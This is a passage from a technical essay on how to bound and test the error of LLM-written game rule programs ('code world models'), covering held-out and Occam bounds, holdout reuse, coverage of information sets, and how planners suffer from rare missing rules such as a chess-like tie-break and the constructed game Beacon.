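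*p* ≤ ln(1/*δ*) / *N*.

For 95% confidence, *δ* is 0.05 and ln(1/*δ*) is about 3. A hundred clean games bound the error at about 3% per game, 300 games at 1%, and 3,000 games at 0.1%. Five clean games give a bound of 60%, or 45% without the exponential approximation. Aguilar Martín proves the bound for inference functions, but the argument works for any part of the program.

The 3% leaves room for real mistakes, such as a missing rule that comes up in one game out of a hundred.

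The 95% means that a program with an error rate above 3% has less than a 5% chance of passing, not that 95% of passing programs have an error rate below 3%. Suppose an LLM writes 1,000 programs, of which ten are perfect and the other 990 each go wrong in 4% of games. About 17 of the faulty programs will pass all 100 games, so most of the 27 or so programs that pass are faulty.

A similar calculation covers programs that fail a few games. One failure in 100 games gives an upper limit of 4.7% on the failure rate at 95% confidence. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, recommends that researchers report such bounds with their test results. For code world models, that would mean reporting the number of clean games alongside the accuracy.

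### Why the bound counts games and not steps

Lehrach and colleagues tested their programs on 10,000 transitions. If those were independent, a perfect score would bound the error at 0.03% per transition. But they came from 100 games, and transitions from the same game have a lot in common. In Bargaining, the deal at the start fixes the goods and both players' values for the whole game, so ten transitions from one game test the program on only one deal. A program that mishandles that deal may fail all ten, and if the deal never comes up, transitions from other games will not reveal the fault, however many are tested.

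The bound is therefore about 3% per game for the five games in which the programs' rule functions made no test errors. Even this bound assumes that the sample included nearly every step of the 100 games, because an unchecked step could contain an error.

The games also have to be new and independent of each other. Aguilar Martín points out that replaying the same recorded games after each revision adds nothing to *N*. Running 100 games from the same random seed doesn't help either, because it produces the same game 100 times.

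The bound also requires what Aguilar Martín calls detectability, which means that the check must detect the error whenever a game reaches an input on which the program is wrong. A test that compares the program's full list of possible hidden states with the true list meets this condition. The inference test of Lehrach and colleagues doesn't, since a function that never outputs the jack can pass it in a million games. For that test, the bound limits only how often a game produces a failed test, and the true error rate may be much higher. If a check detects only a tenth of the errors, 100 games without a failed test bound the error rate at 30% instead of 3%.

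### Programs chosen because they passed

The held-out bound applies only to a program that existed before the games did. Refinement breaks this condition, because the system keeps revising the program until it passes those games. In the extreme case, the program is a lookup table of the games, which is certain to pass them however often it would fail on others.

A bound is still possible if the developer can list in advance every program that the search might return. Take a list of *M* programs. Each one with an error rate above *ε* has at most an e<sup>−*εN*</sup> chance of passing *N* games. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so the chance that any such program on the list passes is at most *M* × e<sup>−*εN*</sup>. Setting this equal to *δ* gives

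*p* ≤ (ln *M* + ln(1/*δ*)) / *N*.

The bound holds for every passing program on the list at once, so it doesn't matter how the search picked one. In the three-card game, the developer knew enough to narrow the rules to eight candidates. With that list, it takes 102 clean games to bound the error of any passing candidate at 5%, compared with 60 for a single program fixed in advance.

An LLM writing Python isn't limited to eight candidates, but the developer can count all the programs up to a given length. There are fewer than 2<sup>*L*+1</sup> strings of at most *L* bits, so for any program of that length,

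*p* ≤ ((*L* + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*)) / *N*.

This is an Occam bound, named after the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. The name goes back to *Occam's razor*, in which Blumer and colleagues (1987) proved that an efficient method for finding, for any set of observations, a nearly shortest rule that fits them is also an efficient method of learning, meaning that its rule will probably be nearly right on new cases.

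A program of 1,000 characters, perhaps 30 short lines, takes 8,000 bits at eight bits per character, which makes the numerator about 5,549. With five games, the formula gives an upper limit of 1,110, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The limit drops below 1 only after more than 5,549 games, and reaches 5% at about 111,000. Most world models are longer than this, at around 10,000 bits according to Aguilar Martín, who also notes that no test in the study had enough games for a bound of this kind and recommends recording fresh games after the program is finished.

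The formula never gives a useful error bound for a lookup table. The bound is above 1 whenever a program takes more than about 1.44 bits per recorded game, and a table needs far more than that for each game it stores. Recording more games therefore makes the table longer without making the bound useful.

### What the Occam bound means for programs written from rules

An upper limit above 1 provides no information about the error, so it doesn't imply that a program that has passed five games is probably wrong. The programs for connect four passed a handful of recorded games and then made no errors on the test set.

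The bound also doesn't show that short programs tend to be true. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) objects to the common idea that results of this kind explain or even prove Occam's razor. The derivation supports this objection, because it uses only the fact that there are few short programs. A list of equally many very long programs, drawn up before the games, would give the same bound. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* similarly warns that the original papers and influential textbooks make it easy to read a justification of simplicity into theorems that assume noiseless, independent samples.

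Counting every string of 8,000 bits is also very wasteful, since almost none of them are Python, let alone attempts at the rules of the game. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) raises the same problem for prompts, where counting all possible wordings makes the bounds useless on small samples. The usual remedy is to share out the allowance for failure unequally. Before recording any games, the developer gives each program *h* a weight *P*(*h*), with the weights adding up to at most 1, and allows it a failure probability of *δ* × *P*(*h*). The same argument then gives

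*p* ≤ (ln(1/*P*(*h*)) + ln(1/*δ*)) / *N*.

A language model can supply the weights. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023) does this for the prompts that tell an image classifier what to look for. A prompt gets a strong guarantee if it works well on the training data and the language model assigns it a high probability. The resulting bounds were surprisingly tight, even on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses a related method, measuring how many bits it takes to describe a trained model to someone who already has the base model.

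For a world model, the natural weight is the probability that an LLM would write the program given only the rules of the game. Suppose the 1,000-character program is 300 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the LLM gives each token a probability of 0.9 on average. The program then takes 46 bits instead of 8,000, and a 5% bound requires about 690 games instead of 111,000, though five games would still be too few to give any useful bound. Nobody has published such a calculation for a code world model, and the 0.9 is only an illustration, but it shows how much the written rules could reduce the number of games needed.

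These weights must come from an LLM whose prompt leaves out the recorded games. Lehrach and colleagues put sample tests in their opening prompt, so an LLM's probabilities given that prompt wouldn't qualify. The calculation would also reveal copying from the recorded games. An LLM given only the haggling advice that served as the rules of Bargaining would hardly ever produce the program's long list of deals, so each deal would add many bits and weaken the bound.

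If the LLM writes a program from the rules alone and the first draft passes, the ordinary held-out bound applies, because the program existed before the tests. The developer can then claim an error rate below 45% after five games, or below 3% after a hundred.

An LLM can also speed up the search without improving the bound. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025), an LLM proposes likely programs, which replaces a search through all short programs in order of length. The number of examples required for the guarantee still grows with the length of the program, because the guarantee must cover every program up to that length.

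### Using the held-out games more than once

If the finished program fails a held-out game, the developer might show the LLM the failure and run the revised program on the same 100 games. Even if the revised program passes them all, the developer can no longer claim the 3% error bound, because the LLM used a result from those games to revise the program.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* how misleading a held-out score can be when the held-out cases also helped choose the predictor. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with a random label and random values for 10,000 variables. The variables had no relation to the labels, so no method could be expected to be right more than half the time on new cases. Their simulated analyst kept only the variables that correlated with the label in the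 same direction in both sets, took the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set, and let them vote on each label. The vote was right on more than 63% of cases in both sets, because the analyst had selected variables that happened to correlate slightly with the held-out labels, and the vote combined those chance correlations.

Reusing the held-out games weakens the bound more when more information about them reaches whoever writes the next program. Dwork and colleagues account for this by counting the possible messages. If everything the developer has learned from the held-out games fits into *k* bits, there are at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> possible messages, and each leads to one next program (treating the LLM's random choices as fixed). The union bound then covers 2<sup>*k*</sup> programs instead of one. The table gives the resulting limit on the error of a program that finally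 passes all 100 held-out games.

| What the developer learns from each failed attempt | Error bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the first program passes | 3.0% |
| Only that it failed, with up to 10 attempts | 5.3% |
| Only that it failed, with up to 500 attempts | 9.2% |
| The exact score out of 10,000 steps, with 10 attempts | 86% |
| One failed test with a 1,000-bit error message | None |

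The bound loosens surprisingly little in the first rows. If the developer learns only that each attempt failed, the sequence of programs is the same as it would have been without the held-out games, which affect only where it stops. Choosing among finished candidates, as Dong and colleagues did, also loosens the bound little, because the held-out games don't influence how the candidates are written. If a developer writes twenty candidates first and then picks one that passes 100 held-out games, the bound rises from 3% to 6%.

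A thousand bits of feedback, or 125 characters, removes the guarantee, and the error message from one failed test is longer than that. The revised program may still be better than the old one, but the developer needs new games to show that.

Dwork and colleagues also offer ways to reuse a held-out set safely. One, SparseValidate, answers only yes-or-no questions and stops after a set number of failures, much as in the second and third rows of the table. Another, Thresholdout, compares the scores on the training and held-out sets. If they are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the held-out cases. If they aren't, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, although the reported accuracy could be off by up to four percentage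 points.

That is too coarse for a developer who wants an error rate below 3%. With the proof's constants, checking ten programs to within five percentage points would also take about four million games. Dwork and colleagues say these constants aren't meant for direct use, and much less data was enough in their experiment. When the real game takes little compute to play, recording another 100 games is better.

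### Visiting every information set

The bounds so far limit how often errors occur but don't locate them. In a small enough game, random play can give a stronger guarantee by reaching every situation at least once. Aguilar Martín proves a coverage theorem of this kind for inference functions. It uses information sets, the groups of states that a player cannot tell apart.

1. Let *q* be the probability that a random game visits the hardest information set to reach. The chance that *N* games all miss a given set is at most e<sup>−*qN*</sup>.
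2. With *I* reachable sets, the chance that the games miss any of them is at most *I* × e<sup>−*qN*</sup>.
3. This is no more than *δ* once *N* is at least ln(*I*/*δ*) / *q*.

If the games visit every set and the check detects every error that occurs in them, a function that passes has no errors. This is true regardless of the program's length or how the developer found the function, even after hundreds of revisions on the same games, because any wrong function would have failed.

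Kuhn poker has 12 information sets, and a random game visits the rarest with probability 1/12, so 66 games are enough to visit every set with 95% confidence. Aguilar Martín used 80 games, and the chance that they missed a set, calculated from the exact probabilities, is at most 0.3%. The held-out bound on the error for 80 games is 3.7%, so in Kuhn poker the coverage theorem gives a much stronger guarantee from the same number of games.

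Leduc poker, with its two rounds of betting, is already too large for the study's 8,000 games to cover reliably. Aguilar Martín counts 576 information sets, and the rarest comes up in about one random game in 2,900, so visiting them all with 95% confidence takes about 27,000 games. The count may also be too low for a strict test, because it groups situations by what the player currently observes, which merges some different betting histories in Leduc poker. Lehrach and colleagues recorded five games, and five games of Leduc poker contain at most 40 decisions.

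Most of the 576 sets matter little to a good player. Aguilar Martín found only 146 of them in 200 games that a planner played against itself using the true rules. The chance that 8,000 random games missed any of these 146 is at most 2.7%, but more planner games might have turned up more sets.

The number of games needed quickly becomes impractical for larger games. If players choose among *b* actions at each turn, a random game follows a particular sequence of *d* choices with probability 1/*b*<sup>*d*</sup>, so each extra turn can multiply the required number by *b*. For Leduc poker, this rough calculation gives 818,000 games, but the exact figure is lower because many situations offer fewer than three actions and several routes can lead to the same set. The held-out bound is more practical for larger games because it doesn't depend on the size of the game. With the 8,000 Leduc games, it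 limits the error of a function fixed in advance to 0.04% per game.

### From one step to a whole simulated game

A mistake at any step of a planner's simulation can make the result wrong. The Bargaining programs of Lehrach and colleagues predicted 98.3% of single steps correctly on the test set. If errors are independent across steps, a 10-step simulation has no errors with probability 0.983<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.84. For 50 steps, the probability is about 0.42.

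Real errors aren't independent, because they come from particular rules and situations. For example, 100 simulations of ten steps each might contain 17 wrong steps in total. If every error falls in a different simulation, 83 simulations are error-free, but that rises to 98 if the errors all fall in two simulations that begin from a deal the program mishandles. Assuming independence gives an error-free share of 0.84, close to the worst case of 0.83, so it is a sensible cautious estimate.

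For longer games, assuming that errors are independent isn't cautious enough, because the same one-step accuracy is compatible with almost any share of error-free games. With a one-step accuracy of 0.98 and games of 50 steps, independent errors would leave 36% of games error-free. If the model gets only the winner wrong in every game, none are error-free. If it gets every step wrong in 2% of games and makes no other errors, 98% are.

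Errors can also cluster in one program. If one of the five Bargaining programs produced all the errors, and its errors were independent from step to step, only 41% of its ten-step simulations would be free of errors.

Each unit test starts from a recorded state, but a simulation continues from whatever state the program last returned. After one error, the program may be in a state that no real game can reach and no test has checked. The error can then lead to more errors, or it can not matter, as when the program loses track of a card that nobody plays again. Multiplying one-step accuracies gives the chance that a simulation has no errors, but doesn't account for what happens after the first one.

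Counting faulty games instead of individual errors avoids most of this arithmetic. A game counts as one failure whether it has one error or twenty, so 100 games without an error bound the share of faulty games at 3%, even if errors cluster.

### The games have to come from the same source

These bounds apply only to games drawn in the same way as the test games, with the same kinds of players and the same starting positions. If random and searching players were equally likely in the test games of Lehrach and colleagues, both players searched in only a quarter of them. Errors could be four times as frequent in those games without pushing the overall rate above 3%, so 100 games without an error bound the rate there at 12% rather than 3%. When every test game comes from random play, the 3% bound applies only to random play, and a planner looking for the best move may mostly examine positions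 that random players rarely reach.

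## When planning reaches situations the tests missed

A planner tries to win, so its games differ from the random games that tests are usually drawn from. Aguilar Martín measured the difference in the chess-like game on a 5×5 board, where a player wins by capturing the other side's general. Random games last 32 moves on average, and 3% reach the limit of 100 moves. When both players search for good moves, the average rises to 52 moves and 43% of games reach the limit.

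Search also makes some errors matter more than others. Suppose a position offers ten equally good moves and one bad move that the program rates above them. A random player picks the bad move about one time in eleven, but a planner picks it every time. If the program instead undervalues one of the ten good moves, the planner avoids it and loses nothing, because the other nine are just as good. Undervaluing a move does harm only when no other move is as good. In the three-card game, a planner whose program omits the jack's win over the king folds every jack, so it never plays the move that would expose the mistake.

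Researchers call the planner's use of such errors model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if some policy, meaning a complete rule for choosing actions, is better than another in the model but worse in the true environment. The paper proves that if policies may change from one time step to the next, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true environment does, or all policies are equally good in either the model or the environment.

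The theorem guarantees only that the model misranks at least one pair of policies, and both could be so poor that no planner would choose either. It also doesn't apply to some wrong models. For example, the three-card program that pays three chips for a show instead of two ranks every policy correctly, because a show is still worth zero on average.

### Prediction and control in model-based reinforcement learning

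In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards or costs. The model-based kind first learns a model of the environment and then plans with it, so its researchers met this problem long before LLMs wrote world models. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a developer who collects data with one policy, fits a model to the data and plans with the model. Compared with any other policy, the planned policy has an extra cost of at most

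*e* + ½ (*c*<sub>plan</sub> + *c*<sub>other</sub>) × *H* × *ε*.

Here *ε* is the model's average prediction error on the kind of data the developer collected. If the model and the environment are both deterministic, *ε* is twice the share of wrong predictions. *H* grows with the range of possible costs and with how far ahead the planner looks, and *e* is how far the planner's policy falls short of the best policy in the model. Each *c* is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often a given policy visits the pair to how often the data collection did.

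A large *c*<sub>other</sub> is unavoidable, since nobody can expect to match a policy that spends its time in unexplored places. A large *c*<sub>plan</sub> is a more serious problem because the planner chooses its policy after data collection has ended. Where data are scarce, the model may badly underestimate costs, which leads the planner to choose policies that go there. Ross and Bagnell also show that the bound is tight, meaning that in some cases the extra cost equals the bound.

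In the chess-like game, skilled players reach the move limit about 14 times as often as random players. An error in how the world model handles that limit can therefore do about 14 times as much damage as you would expect from how often it comes up in random games.

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the wider problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Objective mismatch arises when developers train a model to predict well and then use it to earn rewards, because good predictions do not guarantee high rewards. The researchers compared 1,000 neural network models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot. On recordings of expert control, models that gave the recorded outcomes a higher likelihood tended to earn more reward. On data spread over the whole range of states, there was no clear relationship between likelihood and reward.

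They also made a good cart model worse on purpose. An optimiser adjusted only the last layer, about 1% of the model's parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood slightly improved. This shows that a model can predict well and still lead to poor planning, though it took a deliberate search to find such a model. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the proposed remedies and reported that predictive accuracy is often uncorrelated with the quality of the chosen actions.

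The distance to the goal can also matter. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a neural world model whose one-step errors differed by a factor of seven. The more accurate versions planned better when the goal was near, but planning with the two most accurate did worse than taking random actions when it was farther away. The versions also differed in how much history they used, so accuracy may not explain these results.

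LLM-written programs for physical tasks can fit single steps and still have the wrong structure. In *VisualPatchWorld*, Bai and Xiong (2026) tested six earlier methods with three LLMs on a robot arm with two joints. All the resulting programs moved the fingertip as a free point instead of computing its position from the joint angles. Planners using these programs succeeded at most half the time, and often no more than the 16% achieved with a program that predicted no movement. With programs that included the missing geometry, success rose to at least 84%.

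Unlike a neural network, which is usually slightly wrong almost everywhere, a program for a board game can be exactly right in most positions and completely wrong in a few. Researchers can therefore remove a single rule from the program and measure the effect.

### A tie-break that random games seldom reach

Aguilar Martín did this with the chess-like game from the study by Lehrach and colleagues, removing the tie-break that favours the player with more pieces after 100 moves. About 5% of random games reach that limit, and roughly half of those end with equal pieces. The tie-break decided 76 of 3,000 random games, or 2.5%.

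The paper reports that the tie-break decides about half of games between skilled players. That is hard to reconcile with its other measurements, which found that 43% and 28% of skilled games reached the limit, because the tie-break can only decide games that reach it. By any of these figures, the rule matters far more often in skilled play than in random play.

The main experiment used a hand-written model identical to the true game except that it lacked the tie-break. Two planners, each running 600 simulations per move, played 4,800 games under the true rules. In half of the games both planned with the true rules, and in the other half one planned with the incomplete model. A win counted as 1 and a draw as ½.

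| Match | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True rules against true rules | 0.495 | 0.475–0.515 |
| Incomplete model against true rules | 0.404 | 0.384–0.424 |

The missing rule lowered the score by an average of 0.091 points per game. The games came in 20 batches with different random seeds, and the average loss ranged from zero in two batches to 0.19 points in another. Treating each batch as a single observation gives a 95% interval of 0.065 to 0.117, so the loss is unlikely to be due to chance.

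The omission barely lowers ordinary accuracy. The incomplete model is right about at least 98% of the states its own planner visits, because fewer than 1% are positions at the move limit with unequal pieces. But the planner scores every position at the limit as a draw, so it has no incentive to protect an extra piece as the limit approaches, while its opponent does.

Planners with the true rules also reach the limit often, so the experiment doesn't support Aguilar Martín's description of a planner seeking out its model's blind spot. The model predicts no false reward that would draw the planner to the limit. The planner loses because it has no information about what is at stake there.

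Planners' scores fell further with LLM-written programs that lacked the tie-break. Nine of the 20 programs GPT-5.4 mini wrote had passed their tests. Planners using these nine scored 0.345 over 1,080 games, compared with 0.499 in fair matches with the same seeds, an average drop of 0.154. The drop was between 0.11 and 0.19 for each of the nine programs. With programs written from the complete rules, it was only 0.024.

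Aguilar Martín attributes the larger loss to other imperfections in the LLM's code, which probably explain part of it. But the complete programs lost 0.024, and adding that to the 0.091 for the missing rule gives 0.115, still below the 95% interval of 0.135 to 0.173 for the nine programs.

### The expected harm from a missing rule

The expected harm depends on how likely it is that none of the recorded games triggers the rule, and on how much omitting the rule worsens play. Let *r* be the probability that one random game triggers the rule, and *N* the number of independent recorded games.

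1. All *N* games fail to trigger the rule with probability (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>.
2. If any game does trigger it, a program without the rule fails a test, and the developer doesn't use it.
3. If none does, the program can pass, and the planner then loses an average of *κ* points per game.

The expected harm is therefore

*κ* × (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

For the tie-break, *r* is 0.0253, so the chance that 40 recorded games all miss the rule is 0.9747<sup>40</sup>, or 36%. With *κ* at 0.091, the expected harm is 0.033 points per game. Reducing the chance of a miss to 5% would take 117 games. With only five games, as in the study by Lehrach and colleagues, the chance of a miss is 88%.

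This average includes programs that fail the tests and do no harm. Once a program without the rule passes, as all nine of the LLM's programs did, the developer faces the full harm. A developer who keeps making new records until such a program passes will always end up with a harmful one.

The pass is still useful evidence when the developer doesn't know whether the written rules are complete. Suppose the rules have a 10% chance of omitting a tie-break like this one, and programs written from complete rules always pass. After the program passes on 40 games, the chance of an omission falls to 3.8%.

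Aguilar Martín varied how often the tie-break occurred by changing the move limit. With a limit of 25 moves, it decides 34% of random games, so a sample of 40 games is almost certain to include it. With a limit of 140 moves, it decides 0.7%, and there is a 77% chance that none of the 40 games includes it. The calculation treats *κ* as constant. The best support for this approximation is that as the limit rose from 30 to 60 to 100 moves, the share of games that reached it rose from 18% to 24% to 28% for skilled players, while it fell from 44% to 7% for random players.

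Measuring *κ* takes thousands of games, but a theorem gives an upper bound. Suppose one copy of a planner uses the true rules and another uses the faulty program, and both get the same random numbers and opponent. They make identical moves until the search first queries the program about something it gets wrong. If that never happens during a game, both get the same score; otherwise their scores differ by at most 1. So *κ* can't exceed the probability that the search makes such a query at least once in a game.

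For the tie-break, this bound is probably close to 1, which makes it useless. The planner's simulations finish with random moves, and about 2.5% of random games end in the tie-break, so around 15 of the 600 simulations for the first move should too. Aguilar Martín compares the measured loss with the 28% of skilled games that reach the limit, but that figure is only a minimum for how often the search reaches the faulty region, so it can't cap the loss. The bound is more informative for rules that the search seldom reaches. If the search reaches the faulty region in one game out of a hundred, the error can lower the average score by at most 0.01 points per game.

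### Beacon, a game that hides a faulty inference function

The same thing can happen with hidden information. In Aguilar Martín's game Beacon, an inference function passes thousands of checks, but the agent using it then loses every game.

Each of the two players gets a hidden type, 0 or 1. They take turns until each has made eight moves, and every move is also 0 or 1. A player of type 0 must play 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and a player of type 1 must play 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Any other move loses immediately. In the final round, each player guesses the other's type. If only one guess is right, that player wins. Otherwise the game is a draw.

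The guess is easy for a competent player, because a single safe move reveals the opponent's type. Random players reach the guess in only one game out of 65,536, because each must choose the safe move eight times in a row. The average random game ends after two moves.

The faulty inference function, which Aguilar Martín wrote by hand, is correct until the final round and then returns the wrong type. It produced no mismatches in 8,156 checks across 2,000 random games. This result was likely, because 2,000 random games have a 97% chance of never reaching the final round. Skilled players always reach it, and a planner using the faulty function guesses wrong there. That planner lost all 1,200 of its games against a planner with the correct function, while two planners with the correct function drew all 1,200 of theirs.

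Listing the cases proves that the fault lowers the faulty player's score by exactly half a point per game. The faulty player loses in all eight cases, which come from four combinations of types and two seats for that player.

The held-out bound is correct here but gives no protection, because it applies only to random play. After 2,000 random games without an error, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most 0.15% per random game, and the true rate is about 0.0015%. But the error occurs in every skilled game. In a shorter game, with four moves per player instead of eight, 2,000 random games would almost certainly have exposed it.

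### Games in which passing was enough

Aguilar Martín first looked for the problem in games with complete rules and didn't find it. Of 30 programs that GPT-5.4 mini and the smaller GPT-5 nano wrote for generalized tic-tac-toe, the original chess-like game and Trike, 23 passed tests from 40 random games. Those 23 were at most 0.8 percentage points less accurate on the states their planners visited than on random play. The other seven failed their tests, so a developer would have rejected them.

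Rules that were both rare and important were hard to find. Aguilar Martín tried six others before settling on the tie-break, five in Connect Four and one in the chess-like game. For each, the table also gives the chance that a record of random games would contain no example of it.

| Rule | Random games it decides | Effect on play | Missed by 40 games | Missed by 5 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last player to move on a full board wins | 0% | None | 100% | 100% |
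| Four in a row through a corner loses | 3% | Weak | 30% | 86% |
| Filling the top of the centre column wins | 12% | Strong | 0.6% | 53% |
| Three in a column in the centre wins | 23% | Strong | Under 0.01% | 27% |
| A 2×2 square wins | 38% | Strong | Under 0.01% | 9% |
| Infantry reaching the far side wins (chess-like game) | 75% | Strong | Under 0.01% | 0.1% |

None of the six was both important enough to matter and rare enough to be missing from 40 games. In these games, random players also reach most of the winning patterns that a planner can force. The result is less reassuring for a developer with only five recorded games, who would miss the 12% rule more often than not and so depends on the written rules being complete.

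Poker was safe for a different reason. Skilled players fold weak hands instead of raising again and again, so the longest betting sequences come mainly from random play. Aguilar Martín made longer sequences possible in Leduc poker by allowing more raises per round. With up to four raises, skilled players never reached a situation that random play had missed. With six, about 1% of their decisions were in such situations.

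A program that matches the true rules exactly removes this problem. In the sprint world, Schwoebel and colleagues had a planner examine every sequence of three actions inside such a program. The planner scored 7.5, the same as with the true environment, while a simple rule of thumb scored 5.0 and random actions scored 3.8. When a language model predicted the next states directly, the planner could feasibly look only two actions ahead and scored 0.0, though some of the model's replies were unreadable and were treated as predicting no change.

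A program that has passed its tests makes its planner lose points only if it contains an error that the record missed, the planner relies on the faulty part, and the error changes a move that affects the result. Complete rules usually prevent such errors, and in Connect Four, 40 random games would expose the omission of any rule that mattered much. In poker, skilled players mostly stay within the situations that random play covers. Aguilar Martín built the tie-break and Beacon to meet all three conditions, so they show that the problem can occur but not how often it occurs in ordinary games.

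### Match results in games not designed to show the problem

Lehrach and colleagues chose their games for other reasons, so their matches are a fairer sample. The table gives wins, losses and draws for planners using LLM-written programs, with 100 games in each seat. The last two games have hidden information. Their programs come from open-deck learning and guess the hidden past moves.

| Game | Against a planner with the true rules | Against Gemini | Against random moves |
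|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 0–0–200 | 5–0–195 | 172–0–28 |
| Connect four | 97–103–0 | 200–0–0 | 200–0–0 |
| Generalized tic-tac-toe | 125–75–0 | 182–17–1 | 200–0–0 |
| Generalized chess | 67–60–73 | 200–0–0 | 200–0–0 |
| Backgammon | 15–185–0 | 200–0–0 | 196–4–0 |
| Quadranto | 17–10–173 | 166–26–8 | 58–9–133 |
| Hand of war | 51–133–16 | 68–118–14 | 66–119–15 |

In five of the seven games, the planner did about as well as one with the true rules, or better. Its lead in generalized tic-tac-toe probably comes from an LLM-written value function that the other planner didn't have. It had the same advantage in Bargaining, where it averaged 7.8 points to the other planner's 5.4. In Leduc poker it lost about 0.2 chips per game, a small amount in a game with so much luck. It clearly failed at gin rummy, but the programs for that game had never passed their tests.

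In backgammon, the true-rules planner won 185 of 200 games, even though the programs had passed every test and were almost always right on new games. Lehrach and colleagues report this result in a table but don't discuss it, and they write that neither planner clearly wins in any of the games without hidden information. One possible cause of the lopsided score is that the programs give the dice rolls the wrong probabilities, which the tests don't check. Another is that the programs' errors fall in decisive positions.

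Hand of war is the only game in the table in which the planner lost to random moves. In the second seat, the planner won 33 games, lost 62 and drew 5 against random moves, and its record against Gemini is identical. That could be a copying error, but its results in the first seat are almost as bad.

Transition accuracy doesn't explain the losses. The losing programs correctly predicted 98.1% of steps in the test games. Another batch, whose inference functions guessed the hidden state directly, correctly predicted 97.8% and beat the random opponent 122 to 52. Inference accuracy on the test games differed more, at 94% for the losing batch and 100% for the winning one, so the inference functions may have caused the losses.

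Transition accuracy was slightly higher in the matches against Gemini than in the test games, so there is also no sign that the planner lost by reaching positions where its programs were wrong more often. Forfeits account for much of the margin in those matches. Without them, the planner's record is 52 wins and 68 losses.

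## Choosing stronger checks before and during use

The Hand of war programs passed every test drawn from the recorded games and still lost to random moves. A developer can choose among several other checks to look for such faults before using a program. The table lists them roughly from least to most work, although a search for counterexamples can take the most work in a large game.

| Check | What it needs | What can still slip through |
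|---|---|---|
| Fresh games after the program is finished | Access to the real game | Rules that random players seldom reach |
| Games by skilled players | A skilled player and the true answers | Situations that this player avoids |
| Search for counterexamples | A trusted copy of the true rules | Errors in positions the search didn't visit |
| Declared properties | Facts that hold in every position | Wrong rules that break none of them |
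| Extreme actions | Knowledge of the game's limits | Errors in ordinary positions |
| Matches between candidate programs | Several programs for the same game | Mistakes that the programs share |
| Formal proof | A precise specification | Mistakes in the specification |

### Fresh games and skilled players

The simplest check is to record new games once the program is finished and test it on them. If 100 new games produce no mismatch, the developer can put the error rate below about 3% per game, and this takes little time if the game runs quickly. The developer can also run stricter tests on the new games than on the old ones. If the game has hidden cards, these tests check that every move the program guesses is legal and that the guess matches the player's latest observation.

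Fresh random games still miss situations that random players seldom reach, so the next step is to add games by skilled players. Aguilar Martín tried this on Beacon, where a faulty inference function had passed all 8,156 checks in 2,000 random games and then lost every match. In a new sample of 1,999 random games and one game played by a planner that used the true rules, the function failed 4 of 8,190 checks, enough to reject it.

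All four failures come from the final round, which a planner with the true rules always reaches. The check compares each player's list of possible hidden states with the true list at each of the two guesses, and the faulty function gets all four lists wrong.

One skilled game was enough because this fault appears in every skilled game. If an error appeared in only one skilled game out of a hundred, a single skilled game would miss it with 99% probability, and the 1,999 random games might not help at all. Bounding the error at 3% per skilled game takes about 100 skilled games without a mismatch. Aguilar Martín proves more generally that if a share *λ* of the *N* games comes from the skilled player, the usual bound applies to skilled play with *λN* in place of *N*. Testing 8,000 games of Leduc poker without a mismatch, half of them skilled, would bound the error at 0.075% per skilled game without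 enumerating the information sets.

Finding the missing tie-break in the chess-like game would take more than one skilled game, but far fewer games than random play needs. If the tie-break decided a fifth of skilled games, 14 skilled games would have a 95% chance of including it at least once, while random play would need 117 games for the same chance. In one experiment, Aguilar Martín added skilled games to the record, and the score of a program without the tie-break fell from 1.000 to 0.9996. The drop was small because only about two of the recorded steps involved the rule. A developer who rounds scores to three decimals would still have seen 1.000 and accepted the program.

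The guarantee covers only the kind of player who supplied the games, and another strong player might reach different positions. This matters little in Leduc poker. Aguilar Martín computed a strategy for the game that even a perfect opponent could exploit only slightly. On average, the situations missed by 8,000 random games would account for just 0.013% of that strategy's decisions.

### Searching for a counterexample

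A search for counterexamples doesn't need a skilled player. Aguilar Martín's version starts at the beginning of the game, applies the legal moves under the true rules, and always continues from the deepest unfinished position. At each position it compares the inference function's outputs for both players with the true ones, and it stops at the first mismatch. In Beacon it rejected the faulty function after 17 positions and 34 comparisons.

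Beacon suits this search unusually well because every unsafe move ends the game. Each position has only one continuation, and the 17th position is already in the final round. If three moves were safe at each of the 16 turns, there would be 43 million ways to reach the final round, and finding an error in just one of them could require checking about that many positions. If the search runs out of time without finding a mismatch, the model could still be wrong at any position the search didn't visit.

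### When there is no trusted copy of the rules

Both remedies for Beacon rely on a trusted implementation of the true rules to generate the positions and supply the correct list of hidden states for each one. Using the program under test to generate positions instead is risky, because its mistakes can keep the games from reaching the positions that would reveal them.

Records of real games between strong players can replace the skilled planner. If the players reveal their hidden cards at the end, the developer can check that the inference function never ruled out the cards they held. This catches a function that rules out the actual cards, as the one for Beacon does, but not one that keeps the actual cards but also allows impossible ones.

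When only the inference function is in doubt, the developer can test it against the program's own rules. The developer lets planners play inside the program, where the hidden state is known, and checks that the inference function counts that state as possible. This would have exposed the fault in Beacon, where the rules were right but the inference was wrong. If the rules are wrong too, passing the check shows only that the inference function agrees with them.

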